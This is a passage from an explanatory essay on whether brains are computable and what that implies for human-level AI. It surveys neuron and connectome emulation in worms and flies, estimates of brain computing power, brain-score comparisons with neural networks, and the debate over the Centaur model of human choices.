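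But Lorenz's second run was still plausible weather. Although it was useless as a forecast of the first run, it showed equally well how his simulated atmosphere behaved. Brains seem to be similar. A neuron often responds differently to the same signal, and many connections between neurons frequently fail to pass a signal on. If a bookkeeper's skill depended on the exact state of every cell, this noise would destroy it within moments. Two identical copies of the bookkeeper in identical offices would probably soon say different things, but both could do the accounts.

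Predicting what a particular person will say next Tuesday may therefore be impossible, even with a very detailed brain scan. That would matter to someone who hoped to live on as a computer program that made the same choices they would have made, but human-level AI does not need such predictions. To make this point, Rapaport cites his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro's remark that human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

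Plausible behaviour is not always good enough. A bridge with a plausible design can still fall down if the designer gets the loads or the strength of the steel wrong, and these are facts about the bridge rather than about any engineer's brain.

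## What has neuroscience found by treating the brain as a computer?

Most arguments that no computer could match the mind start from logic or philosophy, but neuroscientists can test the idea on nerve cells. They write a program meant to behave like a neuron, or like an animal's whole nervous system, and compare it with the original. A good match is evidence that a computer can do what the neuron or nervous system does, and the size of the program gives a rough idea of how much computing power that takes.

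*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

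An accurate emulation of a human brain would show that the brain's activity is computable, because an ordinary computer would be doing whatever the brain does. Human-level AI does not require such an emulation.

### Copying one neuron

McCulloch and Pitts treated a neuron as a switch that counts its inputs. A large neuron in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is more complicated. It receives thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, and inputs that arrive close together on one branch can affect each other before the signal reaches the cell body.

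To measure how much this adds, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to copy a neuron and checked how big the networks had to be. They began with a standard simplified model, the integrate-and-fire neuron. Inputs raise its voltage, which gradually leaks away, and if the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A network with a single unit between its inputs and its output copied this model almost perfectly.

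They then tried to copy a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, which solves thousands of equations to calculate the voltage along the dendrites. They gave the simulated neuron random inputs and trained networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether it would fire. Many designs failed, but one with seven layers of 128 units worked. Given a millisecond in which the neuron fired and one in which it didn't, this network assigned the higher probability of firing to the correct one 99.1% of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the number of layers needed at five to eight. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the authors' research centre in Jerusalem, converts this to about 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons for each real one.

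Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let in more current when the membrane around them is already excited. Two neighbouring inputs can therefore have a bigger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Human neurons may be harder to copy than rat ones. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth did worse at copying a simulated human neuron than a comparable rat neuron.

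Comparing a brain with an artificial network by counting neurons therefore underrates the brain. But the number of layers a network needs to copy a neuron depends as much on the network's design as on the neuron. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model designed to work more like a neuron, with built-in memories of past inputs that fade at different speeds. The model needed a few thousand adjustable numbers to match the same type of simulated neuron, while the layered networks had needed millions.

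In all these experiments, one program copied another, so they could not have found anything uncomputable. They measure how much computation it takes to imitate a neuron. The question of computability depends more on how well the detailed simulations match living cells. Beniaguev and colleagues write that such simulations can account for nearly all the complicated electrical effects that experimenters have found in dendrites. That is good evidence, but only about the effects found so far in single cells.

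### The worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. In 1986, after about 15 years of work, John White and his colleagues published a map of its nervous system, the first complete map, or connectome, for any animal. Their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed electron microscope photographs. The map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that affects the next, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly between cells.

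Forty years later, nobody has a program that does everything the worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an ordinary home computer is powerful enough for the simulation, but researchers lack the measurements they need to build it. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to its inputs. Recordings from living worms could supply some of this, but the worm bends as it moves, which makes its neurons hard to track, and the best recordings cover only about half of them.

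The wiring map also leaves out some of the signals between neurons. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and watched the others respond, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not go where the map suggested, partly because worm neurons also release neuropeptides, chemicals that drift to cells the neurons don't touch. No simulation of the worm includes these. As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can also vary from one worm to the next.

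OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons drive its body without receiving any information back. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added this feedback. It has 136 neurons and 96 muscles, and its creators fitted its synapses to recorded activity. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does, but it still lacks more than half of a real worm's neurons and nearly all of its other behaviour, such as learning and sleep.

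Another group trained neural networks to predict the recorded activity of neurons in 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks predicted well for about 20 time steps, or about 15 seconds. The researchers extrapolated from how much additional data had helped, and estimated that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The worm research supports Allen and Greaves's point about scans, that a diagram of a brain is not enough to run it. But researchers can name the missing measurements, and many of the tools for making them are new, so the research does not support the idea that brains are beyond computation. Scientists could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, for example. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the slow progress partly reflects how few have tried. Still,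 such slow progress after 40 years of work on 300 neurons is reason for caution about reaching human-level AI by copying a human brain.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome, or wiring diagram, of an adult female fruit fly's brain. Its members cut the brain into thousands of thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope, used AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice, and corrected the errors by hand. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives the final count as 139,255 neurons. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which presented the connectome, many neuroscientists had doubted that such a detailed map would be useful.

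In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues tested this by turning the map into a running program with 127,400 neurons. Every neuron is the same simple integrate-and-fire unit. The map gives the number of synapses between each pair, and the chemical each neuron is predicted to release determines whether it excites or inhibits the next. The researchers took the other settings from earlier work, leaving only the strength per synapse to adjust. With their values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses onto it are active at once.

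When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its feeding tube, the proboscis. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part. The researchers switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, and MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and in living flies whose neurons they had altered to respond to light. They predicted from the model that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 also did. This makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, but guessing "no" every time would have got 92 right. Of all 164 predictions they tested, 91% were correct, or 84% if these 106 are excluded.

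That is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. In the model, a group of taste neurons suppressed MN9, which was surprising because researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to weakly salty food. When the researchers activated the neurons in real flies, the flies became less willing to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water.

The model's mistakes also help show what it is missing. Its neurons stay silent until something excites them, so a neuron that inhibits others often has no activity to suppress. The model also leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, and internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues traced one wrong prediction to a neuron that apparently signals with neuropeptides.

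A connectome does not show how fast each neuron reacts or how strong each kind of synapse is. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found these values by training a model of 45,669 neurons in the fly's visual system, wired according to the connectome. Neurons of the same type shared the same settings, so the model had only 734 unknown numbers for its 1.5 million connections. Gradient descent adjusted those numbers until the model could detect movement in short videos.

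The researchers trained the models without recordings of neural activity, so they could use recordings to check the result. Some neurons in a fly's visual system respond when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Experiments had already established which change 32 of the cell types respond to, and the typical prediction of the ten best-trained models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the two families of cells that first detect the direction of movement. Models with the real wiring but random settings did poorly at predicting which cells respond to which direction.

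The method depends on knowing what the circuit is for. Biologists already knew that this part of the fly's brain detects movement, so the researchers could choose a suitable task. Nobody can define the function of most human brain areas that precisely.

### Brains in virtual bodies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had put a fly's brain in a simulated body that walked, ate and cleaned itself. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain was the model Shiu and colleagues had already published, and that the company had not released the new part, the connection between the brain and the body. According to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), a few neurons leading out of the brain control turning, walking speed and feeding. But the FlyWire map does not include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of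 a spinal cord, which contains the neurons that move the legs, so something other than the map must have coordinated the six legs.

Realistic movement in a simulated animal is weak evidence that its brain is modeled correctly. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how Tuthill and three colleagues connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They trained a network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the body walked very much like a fly. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for walking. The trained network had learned to produce the walk from signals unrelated to walking.

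Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found the same problem in popular videos of fly brains playing video games, which people posted that September in response to a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. The fly brain that appeared to play *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music, had been overtrained on a single track and could not play any other. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

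*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes more careful work that researchers at the Janelia research campus in Virginia presented in November 2026. They linked each of 96 leg muscles in a virtual fly to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their corresponding neurons. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating the same neurons made the walking fly turn. This is better evidence than a realistic walk because it compares neural activity in the model with that in the animal.

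In the digital sphinx, training produced good walking from the wrong animal's wiring. A fly emulation that walks well may therefore still fail to match the fly's brain. The result also suggests that AI doesn't have to copy biology.

Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. Eon said it planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. But the largest piece of mouse brain anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same size, roughly a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. Storing images of an entire human brain would take more than two billion terabytes.

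Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and mapping a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also bigger and harder to trace. Even a complete map would lack the measurements still missing for the worm. Unless AI speeds up neuroscience enormously, emulation is unlikely to produce human-level AI in the next ten years.

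### How much computing does a brain do?

People who build AI without copying a brain still want to know how much computing the brain does, because it suggests how much a machine might need. Joe Carlsmith, then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods starts from the signals that pass through synapses:

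- The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Neurons fire on average between once every ten seconds and once a second, so each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second.
- Working out the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 arithmetic operations.

Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives:

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith compared this with estimates from other methods, including one based on the brain's energy use. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

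The single-neuron experiments show that the number of operations per signal is the weakest part of the estimate. A layered network with five million weights does about ten million operations per prediction and has to make a thousand predictions a second, which comes to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 10²¹ for a hundred billion. The leaky-memory model, with perhaps 5,000 adjustable numbers, would reduce the total to about 10¹⁸. Both totals are probably too high, because about four fifths of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that are much simpler than a large cortical neuron.

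At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would do about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years (about 950 million seconds). In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its language model Grok 4, the largest estimate Epoch had published by then.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|
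| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | one two-thousandth as much |

Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, at least one company has already used more computation to train a single model than a brain uses in 30 years. A sceptic who says that computers are far too weak has to defend an estimate well above that range.

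But computing power is not enough without the right program. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, but the chip alone does not provide human-level AI. The worm is an even clearer example, since any laptop has more than enough power to simulate it and nobody knows exactly what to simulate.

The comparison with a lifetime also leaves out the structure a baby's brain has at birth, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. Artificial networks usually start training from random weights. Nobody knows how much of the brain's inherited structure a machine would need, so a fair comparison could use anything from one lifetime's computation to the vastly larger amounts that Shulman and Bostrom calculated for evolution.

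Raw speed can also be a misleading measure, because a computer has to store data and move it around. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can manage. But the simulation would also need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. The work would have to be split among several chips, which would spend much of their time exchanging data.

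### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Some sceptics doubt that neuroscience has the methods to discover the brain's program, however much data it collects. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested those methods on a simulation of the 6502, the chip in the Apple II computer. Engineers completely understand the chip's 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

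Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by studying what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn. Usually this either made no difference or stopped all three games, but some transistors stopped only one. Those transistors did simple jobs that happened to matter for only that game, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that some were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

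They also looked for transistors whose activity tracked what was on the screen, as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a certain sight. They found some whose switching was related to the brightness of the latest pixel, although these had no special role in producing the picture. Other standard methods picked up real patterns, such as the chip's clock signal, but none of the methods showed how the chip fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next.

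This is a serious criticism of how neuroscientists interpret their data, and it should make people wary of claims to have found the brain area "for" some ability. But it is not evidence that the brain doesn't compute, because the methods failed on something that certainly does compute.

The experiment also shows when a wiring diagram is enough to copy a system. Enthusiasts had reconstructed the 6502 chip from photographs, and their copy ran the original games. This worked because every transistor follows the same simple rule, which engineers already knew. Neurons follow many different rules, most of which nobody has measured.

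Neuroscientists have found few reliable links between measurements of the brain and behaviour. For example, people's impression of brightness grows with the logarithm of the physical contrast, so one might expect to find neural circuits that follow the same curve. In *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025) argue that such links may be rare because finding them can be computationally intractable. If so, better methods might not solve the problem, and explaining behaviour in terms of neurons may be impossible.

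Even the worm's 300 neurons can form about 10⁹⁰ groups, so nobody could test every group to see which one controls a behaviour. But researchers do not have to search blindly, and an obstacle that exists in general may not exist for the brains that evolution produced. If Ozkirli and colleagues are right, their result should most worry people who accept the understanding-first argument, because the understanding they are waiting for might never come. Someone can train a network without finding out which groups of neurons control which behaviours.

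### Do brains literally compute?

A successful computer model of something does not show that the thing itself computes. Meteorologists model storms on computers, but few people think that storms compute. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, who wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), applies this point to neuroscience. In *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley*, he accepts computational models as a legitimate way to study the brain, but argues that they provide no evidence that nervous systems compute.

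Kirchhoff's example is a formula that many vision scientists use to describe how the visual system finds edges. The formula blurs an image slightly and then finds abrupt changes in brightness. Taken exactly, it requires a blur that extends to infinity and numbers with endless digits. No physical object can meet those requirements, so Kirchhoff concludes that neurons do not literally carry out the formula. He recognises that an electronic computer cannot carry it out exactly either, though it can approximate it as closely as anyone likes.

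Marcin Miłkowski, also a philosopher, defends the literal claim. He argues that computational models are like other mathematical models in science: they can be accurate even though they simplify, and researchers can test whether they are wrong. In *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, he concludes that no objection has shown that there could be thought without computation. He counts analogue processes as computation, so his conclusion could be true even if no digital computer could match the brain.

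One objection to a broad definition of computation is that everything would compute. Putnam and Searle both argued that one can describe almost any object as running almost any program. Suppose a rock warms in the sun and passes through four temperatures. Someone could label them "even", "odd", "even" and "odd", and claim that the rock has computed that three marks make an odd number, just like the Turing machine for counting marks. If that counted as computation, it would be trivial to say that the brain computes.

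But whoever labelled the rock had to know the answer first. If the row had contained four marks, the Turing machine would have written "E", while the rock would have warmed up exactly as before. A real computer has to respond correctly to inputs it might have received as well as to those it did. Miłkowski asks why anyone buys a new computer if they could describe the old one as running new software. The fly models meet the stricter standard. They predict what will happen when someone activates or silences a particular neuron, and experimenters have shown some of those predictions to be right and others wrong.

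A forecast about AI does not depend on whether neurons compute. Even if Kirchhoff is right that they do not, a computer might still approximate what neurons do closely enough to match a person's work. In the same way, engineers can compute a river's flow well enough to build a dam, even though the river does not compute it.

On that practical question, the models support computability. Where researchers have had good measurements, ordinary programs have reproduced much of what neurons do. The known errors come mainly from things the programs left out. Neuropeptides, for example, are hard to measure, but nobody has given a reason why a program could not include their effects.

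The evidence is thinnest for the abilities that matter most to human-level AI. It comes mostly from single cells and fairly simple behaviour in small animals, apart from indirect comparisons between language models and recordings of human brain activity. Nobody has a neuron-by-neuron model of a person planning a project or having a new idea. A sceptic can accept everything Shiu and colleagues discovered about how a fly decides to eat and still believe that planning and having new ideas require something beyond computation.

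## Do neural networks that predict brains and behaviour work the way the mind does?

Neuroscientists have no wiring diagram of the human brain to build a model from, so many of them take a neural network trained to do a task and check whether its activity resembles that of a brain doing the same task. If it does, they may conclude that the two work alike. That would encourage anyone who expects human-level AI soon, because a machine that already worked like the mind would seem likely to acquire the mind's other abilities.

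### Scoring a network against a brain

The usual comparison has four steps:

1. Record how strongly a neuron responds while an animal looks at, say, 1,000 pictures.
2. Run the same pictures through the network and record the activity of the units in one of its layers.
3. Using 800 of the pictures, find the weighted sum of the units' activity that comes closest to the neuron's responses.
4. Use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the other 200 pictures, and calculate how well the predictions correlate with the recordings.

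A neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest possible correlation, called the noise ceiling, by showing pictures repeatedly. If the ceiling is 0.8 and the network reaches 0.6, its score is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. With people, researchers often use sentences instead of pictures and functional MRI (fMRI) instead of electrodes. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small patches of brain, each containing a great many neurons.

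A high score means that a weighted combination of the layer's units predicts the neuron's responses well. The score can be high even if no single unit behaves like the neuron, because the researchers choose the weights to fit the recordings and may have thousands of units to combine.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues used this method on monkeys. They recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the chain of brain areas that recognise objects. Their network had learned only to sort pictures of objects into categories. It accounted for nearly half of the variation in the neurons' responses that a perfect model could have explained, about twice as much as earlier models. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict these responses better, although nobody had trained them on neural recordings.

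Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported similar results for language in 2021, after comparing 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. The best model came close to the noise ceiling on two of the three sets of recordings, and models that predicted the next word better tended to score higher. Even untrained networks with random weights did fairly well, which suggested that the design itself was somewhat brain-like.

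Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings in 2024 and found a simpler explanation for much of this. In the set they studied most closely, people had read short passages one sentence at a time. Earlier researchers had picked the test sentences at random, so most of them had neighbours from the same passage among the sentences used to fit the weights. Because fMRI signals change slowly, neighbouring sentences produce similar signals, and a predictor can guess the signal for a test sentence from its neighbours without using the sentence's meaning. The researchers built a predictor that contained only information about which sentences were close together in time, and it predicted the signals better than the language models did.

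They then kept neighbouring sentences together when they divided the data. Under this stricter test, the untrained networks predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage predicted. Those two features and a fixed list of word meanings accounted for most of the trained models' score, and only a small part depended on how words combine in context. The remaining resemblance is real, but any system competent with language would have to register which words are in a sentence.

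### Shape and texture

A network can also predict brain activity by responding to a different feature of the same pictures than the brain does. In photographs, things shaped like elephants nearly always have elephant skin, so a network that responds to skin texture may predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with about 22% of those from a standard network trained on photographs.

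The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues built a general objection on cases like this in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). The picture collections used to score networks do not vary one feature at a time, so a good score cannot show which feature produced it. Bowers and colleagues argued that networks reproduce almost none of the findings from psychology experiments that do vary one feature at a time. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a reply to commentators, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues agreed that networks would be important in modelling human vision, but objected to exaggerated claims of similarity.

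Some of the differences are shrinking. In 2023 a Google vision network with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87% of the time. The preference for texture was evidently specific to certain networks and how people had trained them. But a network that chooses shape as often as people do might still recognise it by a different procedure.

### Centaur

Other researchers compare networks with people's behaviour. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented it as a model that can predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

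The researchers collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each experiment as text. One transcript contains instructions to choose between slot machines B and C, then lists each button the person pressed and the points they won or lost. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict people's choices. They left its original weights unchanged and trained added weights equal to 0.15% of the total. The training took about five days on one chip.

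For most of the experiments, psychologists had specialised models, such as formulas for how people weigh a gamble. Binz and colleagues left a tenth of the participants out of the training data and found that Centaur predicted their choices better than the specialised model in all but one experiment. They also tested it on experiments outside its training data. One kept the structure of a training experiment but replaced its spaceships with magic carpets. Another offered three gambling options, which no gambling task in the training data had done. A third used logic questions from a law school admission test, after the researchers had kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

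The table converts their published scores into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three gambling options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

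Centaur's lead is consistent but mostly modest. Its advantage is largest with three options, where the specialised model barely beats guessing.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's activity to predict fMRI recordings of 94 people doing one of the decision tasks. Its predictions were better than those from Llama's activity at every layer they tested. In a second comparison, with five people reading sentences, Centaur's extra training raised the correlation by only 0.007, and the gain was not statistically significant in any single layer.

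### The case against Centaur

Matching people's choices may tell us little about how people make them. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They point out that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, yet Centaur is so flexible that researchers could train it on invented data with that pattern as easily as on real data. Even counting only the added weights, which are the ones Binz and colleagues adjusted, it has about ten for every choice in the data. The full model has about 7,000 per choice, but that ratio exaggerates the problem because the other weights stayed fixed.

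Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur works from written descriptions of experiments, whereas some of the original participants saw pictures or had to press a button quickly. Nobody has given people the written versions to check whether they behave the same way.

Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where people have obvious limits. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could repeat as many as 256. *Centaur: A model without a theory* concludes that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking and behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions.

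Other researchers replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always give one particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made in the original task. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports the suspicion that it had mainly learned patterns in the data. Centaur could still predict people's choices because the transcripts contained their earlier ones. Someone who has chosen the same slot machine six times will probably choose it again, and a model can predict that without using the instructions. Ignoring a clear instruction is still a serious failure for a model of human thinking.

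Predicting the next choice is also easier than producing a whole series of them. When Centaur predicts, it is given the person's real choices up to that point, so its mistakes don't accumulate as they can when it acts as a participant and has to continue from its own choices. Binz and colleagues had it act as a participant in three tasks and found that its behaviour closely matched people's. In one gambling task it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. But a team including Musslick (2025) also tested Centaur as a replacement for human participants and found that, although it predicted well, the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's.

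Centaur's creators, Binz and colleagues, had already weakened one claim before most of these criticisms appeared. Orr and colleagues note that the first draft called Centaur a unified model of human cognition, while the version published in *Nature* uses the phrase only in its conclusion. The conclusion describes turning the model into a theory as the next step. Binz and colleagues did not answer Live Science's questions about the later test before it published its article.

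Their paper partly answers the charge that a black box cannot help to build theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, who differed in how often they were right, had rated them positively. Given the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion only to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the three in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

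The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted correctly and the rule had not. In one, product B had three positive ratings and product A had only two, but the person chose A, which, unlike B, had a positive rating from the best expert. The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. Anyone can read the formula and test it on new people. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers see where the rule fell short, but Centaur did not explain the choices.

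### Clocks and tide tables

Behind the particular disputes is a question about what a good match can ever prove. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the reasoning they found in the literature:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
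3. So it does what people do.

The conclusion follows, but few scientists would defend step 1 if asked directly. They believe the reverse, that a model that does what people do will correlate with people, and step 3 does not follow from that. Similarly, rain makes streets wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because burst pipes also make streets wet.

Guest and Martin illustrate the gap with two clocks that look identical and tell the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Opening the digital clock would teach someone nothing about the springs and gears in the other. In Marr's terms, the clocks do the same thing by different procedures.

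They add that researchers apply step 1 only when it suits them. If correlation went with sameness, a striking difference between a network and a person should count against the network. Engineers can change a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, yet a network then labels it a gibbon. Most researchers respond that the network needs better training or a better design, rather than give up the claim that it resembles us.

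A defender can reply that science rarely offers proof, and that a good match is still evidence. Guest and Martin accept that a claim about what a match "may" show differs from one about what it proves. The strength of the evidence depends on how easily a model with the wrong mechanism could match too. Suppose a network that works like the brain has a 90% chance of a high score, and one that works differently has a 60% chance. A high score then multiplies the odds that the network works like the brain by only 1.5. Scores from randomly chosen test sentences are probably even weaker evidence, because Feghhi and colleagues beat the language models on such tests with a predictor that used no information about language.

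Van Rooij and Guest took the argument further in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), concluding that AI systems are neither minds nor theories of the mind. They compare a model that predicts behaviour to a tide table, which predicts the tides without explaining them. Sailors could predict the tides long before anyone could explain them by the moon's gravity. A network that predicts choices might be a compressed table of the same kind.

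They also distinguish tasks from capacities. A psychologist might study decision-making by asking people to choose between slot machines, but the capacity to make decisions also covers choosing a career or calling off a wedding. Even a model that closely fits people's choices in the slot-machine task is not yet a theory of decision-making.

These points about explanation are convincing. Van Rooij and Guest also claim that today's AI systems are "decoys" that seem human-like but that no amount of training could bring to human-level performance. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij saying that companies "won't even be able to get close". The clocks and the tide table do not support this claim, since both clocks tell the time and a good tide table is accurate. The claim depends on a theorem about learning from data that the two published with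 colleagues in 2024. A footnote in a preprint of the 2026 article allows that AI systems may predict or mimic people on well-defined tasks.

### Networks as experiments

Psychologists who use networks as models often aim for less than copying the mind. Yovel (2025), in *How AI can advance psychological science*, points out that researchers can control everything a network learns from, which they could not do with a child.

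Her main example is face recognition. Upside-down faces are harder for people to recognise than most other upside-down objects. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether such effects come from a mechanism specialised for faces or from general-purpose vision. Researchers trained some networks to identify faces and others to identify objects, and only those trained on faces showed the human-like effects, which supports the specialised mechanism. Yovel leaves open whether a network's training corresponds to a child's experience, to evolution, or to both, so the result does not show how the mechanism develops in people.

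She answers the complaint that this replaces one black box with another by noting that psychologists have spent a century studying a black box. She adds that a network is easier to study than a brain, because researchers can switch off any part of it or retrain it on different pictures.

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, also defend networks as models, but they want models that start from a theory and exclude ones like Centaur that are trained simply to reproduce experimental results. One of their examples concerns the medial temporal lobe, a brain region best known for its role in memory. Some studies found that people with damage there struggled to pick the odd one out of a set of complex pictures, while others found no such difficulty. Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from all the earlier experiments through a vision network and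 found that the earlier researchers had used "complex" for different kinds of picture. People could manage without the medial temporal lobe when the network's activity was enough to identify the odd one out, but needed it otherwise.

Bonnen and colleagues used the network to measure how much one stage of vision could do, and checked the measure against data from patients. This did not require them to assume that the network was a mind.

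Carvalho and Lampinen also reply to the clock example. There are many ways to do a simple job like telling the time, but perhaps only a few ways to do everything a person does. If so, a model that matched people over a wide enough range of natural situations would probably share some of their mechanisms. This is plausible, and it would make resemblance better evidence of shared mechanisms as the tests became broader. But it does not guarantee that more capable networks will become more like brains.

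### More capable and less alike

So far, networks have not reliably become more brain-like as they have improved. Drew Linsley and colleagues found in 2023 that the trend Yamins had reported for vision had reversed. As networks became more accurate at recognising objects in photographs, they became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex.

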